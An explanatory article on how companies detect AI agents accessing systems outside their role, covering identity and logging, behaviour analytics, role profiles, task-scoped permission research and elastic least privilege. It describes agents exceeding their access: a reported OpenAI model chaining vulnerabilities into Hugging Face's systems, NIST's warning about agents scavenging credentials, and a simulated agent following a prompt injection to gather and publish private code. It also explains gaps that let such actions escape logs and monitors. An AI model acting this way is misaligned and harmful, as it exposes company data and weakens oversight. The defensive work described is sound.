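# Detecting out-of-role cross-system access by AI agents

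## What out-of-role access by an AI agent is

Out-of-role access is access to a system or data that an AI agent's job and current task do not require, whether or not the agent's credentials allow it. It falls under the part of computer security that deals with insiders, the people and programs that already have valid access to a company's systems. An AI agent here is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and company systems. It takes an instruction, fetches any further material the instruction seems to require, works through it and often then acts, for example by sending a message or changing a record. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) stress that such systems make decisions with limited human supervision, and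 list possible company uses ranging from managing calendars to deploying software.

Ordinary automation has a narrower range of behavior than an AI agent. A backup program's account supports one fixed process, so any other activity from that account is suspect almost by definition. An agent chooses its own steps, so two runs of the same assignment may access different systems.

### How an agent gets its credentials

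To access a company system, an agent needs a credential, such as a password, a key or a token (a string of characters that the system accepts as proof of permission). An agent identity is the account or credential under which systems record an agent's actions. Microsoft documents two regular arrangements. In the attended arrangement, called delegated access, a user signs in and the agent receives a token that carries both its own identity and the user's permissions. The agent can reach only what that user could reach. In the unattended arrangement, the agent signs in under its own authority, without needing a user present.

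In practice, some employees share their own passwords with agents, and some developers give agents long-lived keys because that is often the fastest way to get a prototype running, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities and 45.6% used shared keys for them.

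An AI agent's credential usually covers more than any one task needs. According to *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), companies typically fix an agent's permissions when they configure it and include every tool the role might ever use. This practice comes from role-based access control, which assigns permissions by job category. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) explains that role-based access control was a compromise for human staff, because nobody could set permissions afresh for each task. When companies apply it to agents, anyone who manages to redirect an agent can also use the permissions its task doesn't need.

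### The contract-review agent

For example, a company's legal department might run an agent that reviews contracts. When a lawyer assigns it a supplier's draft, the agent opens the draft in the contract store, compares the clauses with the company's standard terms and writes comments. The IT department gave the agent the same read access as any member of staff, which at this company includes the code host, the service that stores source code repositories. For months this makes no difference, but one night at 03:00 the code host logs a series of repository reads under the agent's identity.

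The credential was valid and the agent had permission, so the code host delivered the files. This is cross-system access, which means the same agent using more than one company system. It is unremarkable in itself because many useful tasks need several systems. The hour is also weak evidence of a problem, since agents work around the clock. The company wants to know whether the agent's assigned work that night, contract review or anything else, called for reading code.

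A permission check looks up an identity, a resource and an operation in a set of rules and returns yes or no. It cannot determine whether an agent's access is out of role, because the purpose of the request is normally not among its inputs. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, explain why this matters more for agents than for conventional software. A user states a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it. Different methods use different resources, and permission for one method does not necessarily cover another. An agent can therefore complete its task correctly and still exceed the authority its user delegated. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents that act for organisations, similarly separates the ability to act, which comes from tool access, from entitlement to act, which depends on who made the request, the applicable policy and the current state of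 the records.

Better rules narrow the gap but do not close it. A role is too coarse for judging single actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a support assistant whose permissions should depend on the user, the customer relationship, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. Stronger proof of identity does not help. Otsuka and colleagues note that current methods authenticate a token or a certificate but do not examine the agent's instructions or next action, so even a perfectly authenticated agent can act outside its mandate a moment later.

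Employees' judgement fills some of this gap. Pankit Desai of the security vendor Sequretek, interviewed in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, says that an employee may have a permission and still recognise that using it falls outside the job, but that nobody can assume the same of an agent. This contrast is plausible but easy to overstate, because some employees ignore that boundary, which is why companies monitor insiders.

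A company could remove the contract-review agent's access to the code host. Noyan argues for this kind of prevention because an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have. The argument is strong for access that no legal task will ever need, but weaker for access that some legal tasks need occasionally and unpredictably. Booth and colleagues leave open how to set minimal permissions for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Noyan also concedes that an agent may learn only halfway through a task, for example from a fault report, that it has to open a repository. If companies allow for such cases, somebody has to judge permitted accesses after the fact.

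### Forbidden, out-of-role, unusual, harmful

Four properties of an access are easy to run together. An access is forbidden if a rule or a permission setting denies it. It is out-of-role if the agent's job and current task do not call for it. It is unusual if it departs from what this agent, or agents like it, did before. And it is harmful if it damages the company or someone else, for example by exposing trade secrets. Policy settles whether an access is forbidden, the assignment settles whether it is out-of-role, past records show whether it is unusual, and only the consequences show whether it did harm. Each property can occur alone:

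| What the contract-review agent does | Forbidden | Out-of-role | Unusual | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every week, for assigned reviews, it requests earlier contracts from an archive missing from its permissions, and the archive refuses | Yes | No | No | No |
| Every night since its first day, it lists the code repositories because of a leftover search setting; nobody uses the list | No | Yes | No | No |
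| It reads repositories overnight, for the first time, for a licence audit that a lawyer assigned | No | No | Yes | No |
| During a routine review it saves a redraft that drops the liability cap, and the company signs | No | No | No | Yes |

Most software contains open-source components whose licences impose conditions, sometimes including a duty to publish the code built on them. Before the company sells a product line, its lawyers may need to know which licences apply, and that information is in the repositories. A licence audit, which is a legitimate legal task, can therefore produce the 03:00 reads that looked odd.

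An access that policy forbids can still be part of the job. Noyan invented a software company with six departments and had a language model write 600 task requests that the company's staff might plausibly make. Noyan then compared the requests with each department's permission ceiling, the largest set of permissions that a role may ever hold, and found 46 cases in which a request needed something the ceiling denied. All of them described believable work. In some cases Noyan widened the ceiling, for instance by giving the finance department access to the issue tracker. In others Noyan changed the policy instead. When a person demands their data under European privacy law, the legal department still handles the request, but it must go through the data team and may not query the database itself. The company is synthetic, so the count doesn't measure how often this happens in real firms, but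 the exercise shows that a policy written from the top down can miss ordinary work.

Software that learns from past records will classify the nightly listing of repositories as normal, because it has gone on since the first day. Access monitoring cannot detect the botched redraft, because nothing about the access was wrong.

When the 03:00 entry appears, the security team knows that the access was not forbidden and can tell from older records that it was unusual. The team doesn't yet know whether it was out-of-role or harmful. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* that judging this can require knowing the agent's instructions, whose permissions it was using, and how the access related to the assigned work. The code host's log contains little of this information.

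### What could lie behind the 03:00 reads

At least six explanations would fit the entry:

- The agent has a legitimate new task, the licence audit, and the lawyer who assigned it did not tell the security team.
- The grant is over-broad, and the agent's search function looks through every system that its credential opens, so that a query about indemnities also brings back files from the code host.
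- The agent misread an instruction: a lawyer asked it to check "the repository" for the latest master agreement, meaning the contract store.
- A supplier's draft contained a prompt injection, that is, instructions hidden in material an agent reads, which redirected the agent to the company's code.
- Someone stole the agent's token, perhaps from a configuration file or a log, where NIST says such tokens often lie unprotected, and the agent itself was not running at all.
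- The agent pursued its proper goal by an unintended route and, failing to find a technical annex in the contract store, went looking for it among the engineers' files.

An over-broad grant also makes most of the other explanations possible, since a hidden instruction or a thief can do little with a credential that does not cover the code host. A narrower grant does not rule out out-of-role access, however. NIST warns that even tightly restricted agents may exploit vulnerabilities or pick up abandoned credentials to reach a goal. Simon Hunt, chief product officer of the security vendor Securonix, cites a reported test in which an OpenAI model chained vulnerabilities until it reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

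The log entry may look the same in all six cases. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security firm AttackIQ similarly says that an outsider working through an agent may behave much like the company's own agent pushing against its limits. Baker would ask, among other things, whether the operations make sense given the agent's role.

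### Behaviour analytics and its errors

Security teams faced a version of this problem long before AI agents, because a dishonest employee and a thief with an employee's password both act with valid permission. They responded with user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), which compares an account's activity with its own past. Software collects sign-ins, file reads and similar events over a long period and builds a baseline, a statistical summary of the account's normal behaviour. It then reports departures from that baseline, often as an anomaly score that measures how unusual an access is. Many systems also compare an account with its peer group, the accounts that serve the same purpose. UEBA also applies to machines and programs, which are the "entities" in its name.

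Teams now apply it to agents because the blind spot is the same. Hunt adds that agents explore the limits of their rights much faster than any person could. Microsoft advises companies to write their own detection rules for agents, such as rules for calls outside an agent's normal hours and access to data sources it has never queried. Together, these examples fit the 03:00 reads fairly well. DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike Agentic SOC brings rogue AI under control* reports that CrowdStrike, another vendor, sells a product that learns the normal behaviour of both an agent and its owner and flags departures even when no policy was broken. The terminology is not yet settled. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), a draft specification for exchanging agents' behavioural records, presents the method as the agent equivalent of UEBA, while Hunt uses the same acronym for "Agent and Entity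 Behaviour Analytics".

Organisations' interest in monitoring agents' behaviour exceeds their ability to do it. In a survey by the vendor Abnormal AI, which Pogorelec summarises, 43% of respondents named agents as the area of behavioural monitoring where they would invest most over the next two years. Nearly half rated their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five chose "very" or "extremely" effective. These ratings are self-assessments, so they measure confidence more than performance.

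The analogy to employees also calls for caution, because the method has a mixed record with employees too. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI in cybersecurity, describes behaviour models that analysts must keep retuning and that rarely carry over from one company to another. To tell malicious activity from merely unusual activity, an analyst has to consider the person's role, the current task, the data and the wider organisation, and existing systems still raise far more false alarms than analysts can review. Detection might be easier with agents in one respect. Noyan notes that their tasks arrive as machine-readable text, so a detector could in principle compare an access with the assignment, whereas an employee's assignment often exists only in conversation. But an attacker who can alter that text can also mislead the detector.

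Three measures describe how well a detector works. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate accesses that it flags. Some studies count whole traces instead, a trace being the ordered record of an agent's tool calls during one task. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real problems, and recall is the share of real problems that it flags. A detector that flagged every access would have perfect recall but be useless, and excellent precision might come from flagging almost nothing and missing nearly every real problem. A detector with a low false positive rate can still have poor precision when legitimate accesses vastly outnumber bad ones, because flagging even a small share of them can produce far more false alerts than real ones.

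All three figures depend on what counts as a real problem. If the detector flags the licence audit, the alert is a false positive when the detector is meant to find harmful access, but correct when it is meant to report unusual behaviour. Security teams call a correct alert about harmless activity a benign true positive. The analyst on duty has to do the same work under either definition.

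## Identifying the agent in the logs of several systems

To judge the 03:00 reads, an analyst must first establish who made them and for what task. The code host's log contains part of this information, and the rest is in the logs of other systems, which may identify the same agent by a different name and take their timestamps from a different clock.

### From an action to a log entry

An agent's language model outputs a tool call as text, such as an instruction to read a certain repository, and the runtime (the program that executes the agent) turns it into a network request. The runtime attaches a token, usually obtained from the company's identity provider (the service that checks sign-ins and issues tokens). The code host checks the token and the permissions, delivers the files and writes a log entry. It can log only what arrived with the request, typically an account, a token identifier,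 a repository and a time. The log entry doesn't include the lawyer's assignment because the runtime didn't send it to the code host.

Every other system the agent uses does the same for its own requests. Many companies copy the entries into a security information and event management system (SIEM), a central store where an analyst can find entries that share a value, such as a token identifier, and put them in order. The shared value is often missing. Otsuka and colleagues describe this problem for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Calls to each tool end up in a separate log, with no trail back to the user's request, and a call carries no verifiable reference to the consent or policy decision behind it.

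### Own identity, delegated access and shared accounts

If the contract-review agent has its own identity, its name appears in the code host's log, but the entry does not show who asked for the work. The entry also may not show which copy of the agent acted, since a company can run many copies of one configuration at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends identifiers that distinguish individual instances. Without them, if ten copies were reviewing contracts that night, the analyst would have ten assignments to check.

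With delegated access, the agent can trade the user's token for a new one under the *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* standard (Jones et al., 2020). According to documentation from WSO2, an identity software company, the new token's "sub" field names the user and its "act" field names the agent. The receiving system can see both names, but this helps an investigator only if the system also logs both. If the code host logs only the user's name, the agent's reads look like a lawyer's own. The same happens when an agent reuses the user's token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft specification, notes that existing standards still lack a consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across token formats.

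An agent is hardest to identify when it uses a shared service account. The log might show "svc-legal" for the contract-review agent, two other agents and a backup script, so the analyst has to guess which one acted from indirect signs such as the network address. The Gravitee survey's figure for shared keys suggests that such sharing is common.

An agent can be hard to identify in the logs even when it has its own identity. According to Microsoft, the activity logs of Microsoft Graph, its interface to company data, record requests from agent identities as coming from applications, and requests from agents with their own user accounts as coming from users. To distinguish agents from other applications and users, an analyst has to join these entries with the sign-in logs. The sign-in logs mark agents, but according to Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic*,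 monitoring rules that companies wrote before these markings were introduced do not recognise them.

The problem grows when one agent hands work to another. Each may present a valid identity even though the link to the original request has been lost. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this the attribution gap. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

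### The fields of a usable record

A record that supports an investigation needs at least eight fields:

| Field | Question it answers about the 03:00 reads |
|---|---|
| Agent | Which agent, and which running copy of it, made the request? |
| Requesting user | Whose work was it doing, and whom can the analyst ask? |
| Task | Was the assignment a contract review or a licence audit? |
| Tool | Did a broad search return the files, or did the agent open the repository directly? |
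| Resource | Which repository and which files did it read? |
| Time | Did the reads come before or after it opened the supplier's draft? |
| Outcome | Did the code host deliver the files or refuse? |
| Model and prompt version | Did someone change the model or its standing instructions shortly before? |

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a log entry for a single tool call that links the session, the agent's current plan, the call and the credential. An investigator could then look up which calls used a certain credential after the plan changed. *Auditable Agents* (2026) adds the call's full arguments and output, which would show whether the agent fetched a licence file or the whole source code.

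### Joining three log rows

Suppose that the contract-review agent ran unattended under its own identity, and that both the contract store and the code host accept the same token and log its identifier. The three invented rows below come from that night:

| Log | Recorded time | Account | Token | Action and resource | Outcome | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | 02:58:40 | contract-review-agent | T-58 | Issue token, no user present | Success | – |
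| Contract store | 03:00:20 | contract-review-agent | T-58 | Open supplier draft 4471 | Success | REV-4471 |
| Code host | 03:00:05 | contract-review-agent | T-58 | Read repository "billing-engine" | Success | – |

The token identifier links the rows. The agent received T-58 at 02:58:40, and within two minutes someone used that token to read the billing repository and open a supplier's draft. The task number matches a review in the legal department's work list. This review is probably the agent's task, and the analyst can ask the lawyer listed as having assigned it.

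The link between the repository and that task is still an inference. The code host recorded no task, and the agent may have been working on a licence audit under the same token. A thief could also have used a copy of the token while the real agent was reviewing the draft. Network addresses might help show whether the token was stolen, but only a task identifier in the code host's log entry would directly connect the read to an assignment. Many companies also issue a separate token for each system, so their analysts have to match the tokens through the identity provider's sign-in records.

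Clock errors can also change the apparent order of events. In the recorded order, the agent read the repository 15 seconds before it opened the draft, so a prompt injection in the draft could not have caused the read. But if the code host's clock ran 30 seconds slow, the agent read the repository at 03:00:35, after it opened the draft, and the injection could have caused the read. Investigators therefore need to know the clock error of each system, or have a way to order events that does not depend on clocks.

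### What telemetry conventions and code hosts record

Much of the missing context exists in the agent's runtime, which can export a trace of its tool calls. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for this data in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. They include the agent's identifier, name and version, the model, the data source and a conversation identifier, which is the closest field to a task number. The standard list for running an agent has no field for the requesting user. Recording the agent's instructions and messages is optional, and OpenTelemetry warns that they may contain sensitive information. A company that leaves them out protects its clients' contracts but loses the best evidence of what the agent was asked to do.

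The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are still unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they had the status "Development" there and no official release.

Code hosts log activity by account and repository. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists fields that include the actor, a hashed token, the token's identifier and permissions, the repository and a request number. *Audit log events for agents* adds a marker that the actor is an AI agent, the person who initiated the event and, if an agent session caused it, a session identifier. Enterprise owners can view events from the past 180 days. Code changes are even easier to trace. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes commits that name the Copilot agent as author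 and the requesting person as co-author, with a link to the session's log.

These features cover GitHub's own coding agent well. They are less useful for the contract-review agent, whose session runs elsewhere and which may access the code host like any other token holder. The commit link does not help either, because reading a repository produces no commit.

### Signed and chained events

Sharif's AEBA draft proposes one event format for agents on any runtime. Sharif published the current version on 26 August 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It has a single author, has not been adopted as a standard, and expires in February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

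In AEBA, the runtime writes a structured event for each observable action. The mandatory fields include identifiers for the event, the agent and the runtime, a timestamp in whole seconds, a sequence number, the event's type, and a payload with details such as the tool's name and arguments. Each event also contains a hash of the previous event, which is a short fingerprint computed from its data that in practice changes if the data changes. The agent's first event has 64 zeros instead.

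The agent or its runtime then signs the event with a private key. The signature covers the time, the sequence number, the two identifiers and a hash of the whole event. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content.

Suppose the repository read is event 42 and somebody deletes it. The numbers jump from 41 to 43, and the hash stored in event 43 does not match event 41. Changing event 43 to hide the gap would invalidate its signature, so the culprit would need the private key to sign it again. Deleting the newest events is harder to notice, because the gap appears only when the agent's next event arrives.

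Sequence numbers also give the order of one agent's actions without relying on a clock. In the example, they would show whether the agent opened the draft before it read the repository. The order of events from different agents still depends on timestamps. Sharif recommends rejecting events whose timestamps differ from the receiving system's clock by more than 300 seconds, but two runtimes' clocks could still differ by almost ten minutes under that rule.

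Signatures protect the record after the runtime has written it. An agent that follows a hidden instruction still produces valid events, and a thief with the signing key can produce them too. Sharif relies on baselines to catch such cases. The mandatory fields leave out the requesting user and the task, although an implementer could put them in the payload. Separate delegation events record when one agent passes authority to another. The draft requires every event to carry a nonce, a value used only once, but the field list contains nothing by that name. Sharif accepts that the chain may lose some integrity if a company erases personal data from the store, as privacy law may require.

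### Agents and actions missing from the logs

An event format doesn't help if nobody records the action. If an engineer has already copied a repository to a laptop, an agent on that laptop can read it without contacting the code host. Cantina's *Who was the agent acting on behalf of* points out that GitHub's audit log also excludes the prompts that users send to Copilot on their own machines. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a partial remedy from July that lets some enterprise customers send their SIEM the prompts, responses and tool calls from Copilot sessions, including those in local editors. Other companies' agents need their own logging.

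An unregistered agent is even harder to identify. If an employee installs one and gives it a personal password, the code host's logs identify only the employee. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested whether a company can find such agents on its Windows computers. Their program, Agent Detector, looks for processes that both connect to a known language-model service and run commands, and combines this with evidence from configuration files and installed software.

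The main test used 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads on one workstation, with five runs at ordinary user rights and five as administrator. The agents contacted real model services but used invalid keys, so no model directed them. Three of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as an agent but connected to an ordinary service such as a software package index. For comparison, Canale and Soulis tried two rules based only on the pattern of processes and connections.

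With ordinary user rights, those two rules found 9 and 10 of the 12 agents, but each flagged 4 of the 9 harmless workloads, including every twin. Agent Detector found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged no harmless workload. The twins account for the difference, because they differed from the agents only in the identity of the remote service. With administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 agents.

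The perfect score overstates how well the detector performs. Canale and Soulis had corrected two of its rules after seeing errors on the same test, and two of the agents appeared in only three of the five runs. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 0.74 to 1.00. The scans also began seconds after each agent started, whereas the program normally scans once an hour.

Separate tests showed that detection depends on timing. Scans at random moments found an intermittently connected agent 15 times out of 40. Some model services share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector identifies them from Windows' temporary list of recently looked-up names. When 12 agents each kept such a connection open for six minutes, the detector could no longer identify any of the connections after 295 seconds. It also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside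 a Linux environment on the same computer, and one that reached its model through an unknown intermediary.

When the detector finds an agent, it reports the program, the computer and the user. It is designed not to read prompts, conversations or file contents, so the security team still has to check the server logs to learn which company systems the agent used.

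## Writing down what an agent's role permits

After tying the 03:00 reads to the contract-review agent, the analyst compares them with the agent's job. This is easiest if the company wrote a role profile before the agent started work, listing the systems, data, times and actions the job involves.

### The contents of a declared profile

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named owner and an explicit purpose, and limiting it to the resources and tools its tasks need. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) offers a fuller template for an agent's profile, which sorts the agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and assigns a checkpoint and an approver to every action with serious consequences. Each profile covers one agent in one workflow, so a company using the same agent for contracts and for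 hiring would write two profiles.

A profile for the contract-review agent might look like this:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare suppliers' drafts with the company's standard terms and comment on them |
| Owner | Head of commercial contracts |
| Systems | Contract store, library of standard terms, legal work list |
| Data classes | Contracts and drafts; no personnel files, customer records or source code |
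| Permitted actions | Read contracts and terms; comment on a draft that a lawyer has assigned |
| Conditional action | Read source code repositories, for a licence audit only |
| Prohibited actions | Change a signed contract; send anything outside the company |
| Forbidden combination | Suppliers' drafts and source code under the same token |
| Times | Any hour, if there is an open assignment |
| Review | Every six months, and after any change of model, tools or purpose |

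The ban on sending anything outside follows a warning by the software developer Simon Willison. He calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside a "lethal trifecta", because an agent with all three can follow an instruction hidden in the content and leak the data. The contract-review agent always works with private contracts and suppliers' drafts, so the company has to withhold the outside channel.

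The exception for licence audits must be specific enough for a program to check. A lawyer opens an audit assignment that names the product and its repositories, and the head of engineering approves it. The agent may then read the licence files and component lists in those repositories for the next five working days, using a token that does not give access to suppliers' drafts.

The analyst can check the 03:00 reads against this profile. In the log rows joined earlier, the agent used one token to open a supplier's draft and to read the "billing-engine" repository, and the only task number belonged to a contract review. The repository read breaks the profile in two ways, because no audit assignment covered it and the agent combined source code with a draft. It is worth investigating, although the cause might be as harmless as an over-broad search.

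An agent that works overnight has no lawyer present to confirm its assignment. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a "standing delegation" for such cases. The owner signs a record of the agent's identity, maximum scope, schedule and expiry date. The record grants no access by itself. Before each run, the system uses it to create a short-lived credential with a task identifier, a narrower scope and a reference to the owner's current rules. A 03:00 run would then have a task identifier from the start, and any change to the rules would apply from the next run.

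*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that fine-grained permission control is still uncommon in agents. It suggests that agents' add-on skills should declare the permissions they need, as mobile apps do.

### Noyan's three layers

A written profile has no effect until somebody turns it into permissions. Noyan's architecture, published in July 2026, does this in three layers and grants a permission only if all three allow it:

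- **A permission ceiling for each department.** The system looks it up in a fixed table.
- **A task classifier.** This is a separate model that reads the user's request and predicts which permissions it needs. The agent has no say in the prediction, since a compromised agent could invent reasons for wanting more.
- **Prohibited combinations.** These are fixed rules that remove one permission when an agent would otherwise hold a dangerous pair, such as reading the database and sending external email.

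For example, an engineer might ask an agent to summarise one page of the company's internal knowledge base. The engineering ceiling includes twelve other tools, but the classifier reduces the grant to reading the knowledge base.

The 600 synthetic requests described earlier were written to test this design. They come from six departments: engineering, data and analytics, security, customer success, finance, and legal and compliance (60 requests). A language model labelled each request with the fewest permissions it needed from a list of 15, which includes reading code, querying the database and sending external email. One expert independently relabelled 60 requests and disagreed with the model on at least one permission in 20 of them. On review, the expert attributed 10 of these disagreements to human error, 8 to model error and 2 to genuine ambiguity. The labels are therefore reasonably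 reliable, though the same person both relabelled the requests and settled the disagreements.

To compare ceilings, Noyan weights each permission by how dangerous it is. Four permissions count 3 points each, eight count 2 and three count 1, so an agent with all fifteen scores 31. The legal department's ceiling is the lowest, at 16, while engineering's is 26. The legal ceiling allows reading uploaded files but not querying the database. It must also exclude web requests, because the combination rules removed nothing from it and one of them would have removed that permission. Neither of Noyan's papers specifies whether the legal department may read source code. The full ceilings are in the program code released with the dataset.

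These ceilings belong to employees' departments. Noyan leaves fully autonomous agents out of the threat model because they may have no department, but argues that a company should give each one its own ceiling. An unattended contract-review agent could then have a much narrower ceiling than the lawyers it works for.

### What the layers removed

In September 2026 Noyan published an evaluation. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough to run on a company's own computers. Noyan trained it on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. It produces a confidence score for each permission, and the system demands a higher score for a more dangerous one. Noyan then measured how much of the 31-point exposure each arrangement removed:

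| Layers in use | Weighted exposure removed | Test tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Department ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Ceiling, classifier and prohibited combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

The classifier accounted for nearly all of the effect. The ceiling added 0.2 percentage points, but this was not an improvement, because it came from two tasks that needed the permission the ceiling removed. The ceiling is still useful as a backstop, since an attacker who manipulates the request can mislead the classifier but cannot change a fixed table.

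The exposure figure counts every removed permission as a gain, including those a task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. With the classifier alone, the average task kept permissions worth 4.9 points, of which only about 0.5 were surplus. Because the tasks needed the rest, even a perfect classifier could have scored no more than about 85%. The architecture removed almost all the unnecessary exposure, but it also removed permissions that about a fifth of the tasks needed.

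Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a setting would be acceptable for real use only if fewer than 10% of tasks lost a needed permission and the share of grants that were necessary, averaged across permissions, was at least 90%. No setting met both conditions. The 21% is also imprecise because there were only 100 test tasks, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 14% to 30%. When Noyan used a fixed list of approved cases for external email, the figure fell to 18%. The remaining errors were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, so no other single rule would have fixed many of them.

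The ban on certain combinations removed nothing more because the classifier never granted a banned pair. Noyan therefore also tested the ban without the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed it. In that test, the ban cut the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but it also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

The rules blocked so much because they applied to the permissions an agent held, whether or not it used them. For example, every department's agents may read uploaded files, so the rule against combining uploaded files with web requests took web access away from all the data department's agents. As a result, 28 of that department's 90 tasks failed, although none of them involved an uploaded file. Across all departments, only one of the 57 blocked tasks needed both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan proposes checking the combination while the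 agent works and intervening only when an agent that has used one permission tries to use the other. This is more sensible, but Noyan has not tested it.

### Observe-only mode

The architecture also has what Noyan calls an observe-only mode, which blocks only the tools outside the department's ceiling. The classifier and the combination rules still run, but when the agent uses a tool they would have denied, the system just logs an event. SELinux, a Linux security system, has a similar mode for trying out a policy before enforcing it.

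This turns a permission system into a detector of out-of-role access. Suppose the contract-review agent's ceiling includes the code host. Given the request "review draft 4471", the classifier would probably not predict that the agent needs code. The agent could still read the repository, but the system would log that the read didn't match the assignment. This could work on the agent's first day, whereas a learned baseline needs past records.

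The classifier makes the same mistakes whether the system blocks or logs. Suppose a lawyer writes, "Check whether we can sell the mapping product in its present form." This requires a licence audit, but the request mentions neither licences nor code, so the classifier might not predict that the agent needs to read repositories. If the system enforces the prediction, the audit stops, whereas in observe-only mode it continues and the security team receives a false alarm.

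The classifier left out a needed permission in 21% of test tasks, and each of these tasks would therefore cause a false alarm if the agent used that permission. At that rate, an agent handling 200 legitimate tasks a day would set off alerts on about 42 of them. The number could be higher in practice, because the labels cover only the fewest permissions a task needs, and an agent might reasonably do the task in a way that requires others.

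Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large for observe-only use because its excessive denials no longer interrupt anyone's work, but this overlooks the people who have to read the false alarms. Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, which withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks and so would raise about half as many false alarms as RoBERTa-large. However, it granted at least one surplus permission in 42% of tasks, against 23% for RoBERTa-large at the settings used for this comparison. An agent can use a surplus permission without causing an alert.

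Every test request was legitimate, so the experiment did not measure recall. The training and test requests also came from the same six departments, so the classifier may have learned each department's habits without learning to judge tasks. If so, it would do worse when a company added a new department.

### Legitimate work missing from written policies

A written policy can cause false alarms even without a classifier. A detector that treated Noyan's first ceilings as the definition of each role would have raised false alarms on all 46 plausible requests that conflicted with them.

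The ceilings omitted ordinary kinds of access. Engineering, security and data staff all receive email from outside the company, but their ceilings did not let their agents read email. Data analysts use live information from the web, but their ceiling had no web access. Noyan widened these ceilings. In another case, Noyan changed the procedure instead. Customer records are copied to the data warehouse, so agents should query them there and not in the sales system.

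After these changes, Noyan counted only 3 conflicts. This probably overstates the improvement. Noyan also had the model write new requests under the revised policy, so some conflicts may have disappeared because the requests changed. A real company's staff would keep bringing the same work after a policy change.

A company could find many such omissions by running a new profile in observe-only mode for a few weeks. The agent's owner would review the mismatches and decide whether to widen the profile, change a procedure or call the security team. Frequency alone is a poor guide to that decision, because the repository listing caused by a leftover search setting would appear in the log every night even though it isn't part of the agent's job.

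### Elastic least privilege

With a fixed role, the company must decide in advance whether to include access that the agent needs only occasionally. If the contract-review agent needs source code for a few audits a year, the company can either include source code in the role, which lets the agent read it all year, or change the role manually for each audit. Noyan's classifier narrows the role for each task, but it uses only the initial request, so it can't account for needs that emerge during the work.

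In October, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) proposed an alternative in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. An agent starts with a few permissions and temporarily borrows others, up to a limit chosen by its owner. They call the starting permissions a "baseline", though it is not a statistical summary of behaviour. Their "envelope" corresponds to a permission ceiling, and their "ceiling" is a list of permission combinations that an agent may never hold.

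The agent pays for borrowed permissions from a budget that refills over time. The component that issues credentials calculates the price per minute as

price = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w measures how powerful one borrowed permission is. In the paper's example, w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Each h starts at 1 and is higher if the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent's session already contains. If the combination consists of untrusted content, sensitive data and an outgoing channel, s is 1.5 for a session with one of them and 3 for a session with two. The issuer always refuses the third.

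These properties stay with the session even after the agent gives a permission back, because the agent may still remember what it read. Loans also expire. In the example, a loan lasts at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws everything the agent has borrowed. A request that is allowed in principle but exceeds the budget goes to the owner.

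Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated coding agent that reads a prompt injection in a public forum, with instructions to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to one private repository a minute, and the total price climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. It cannot afford the ninth repository, so the issuer sends the owner a request and adds the agent's next 21 attempts to it. The owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories, although the agent's task was to summarise forum posts. The budget runs out about ten minutes later, and the agent loses access to the eight repositories it had borrowed. The issuer also refuses both of the agent's attempts to publish.

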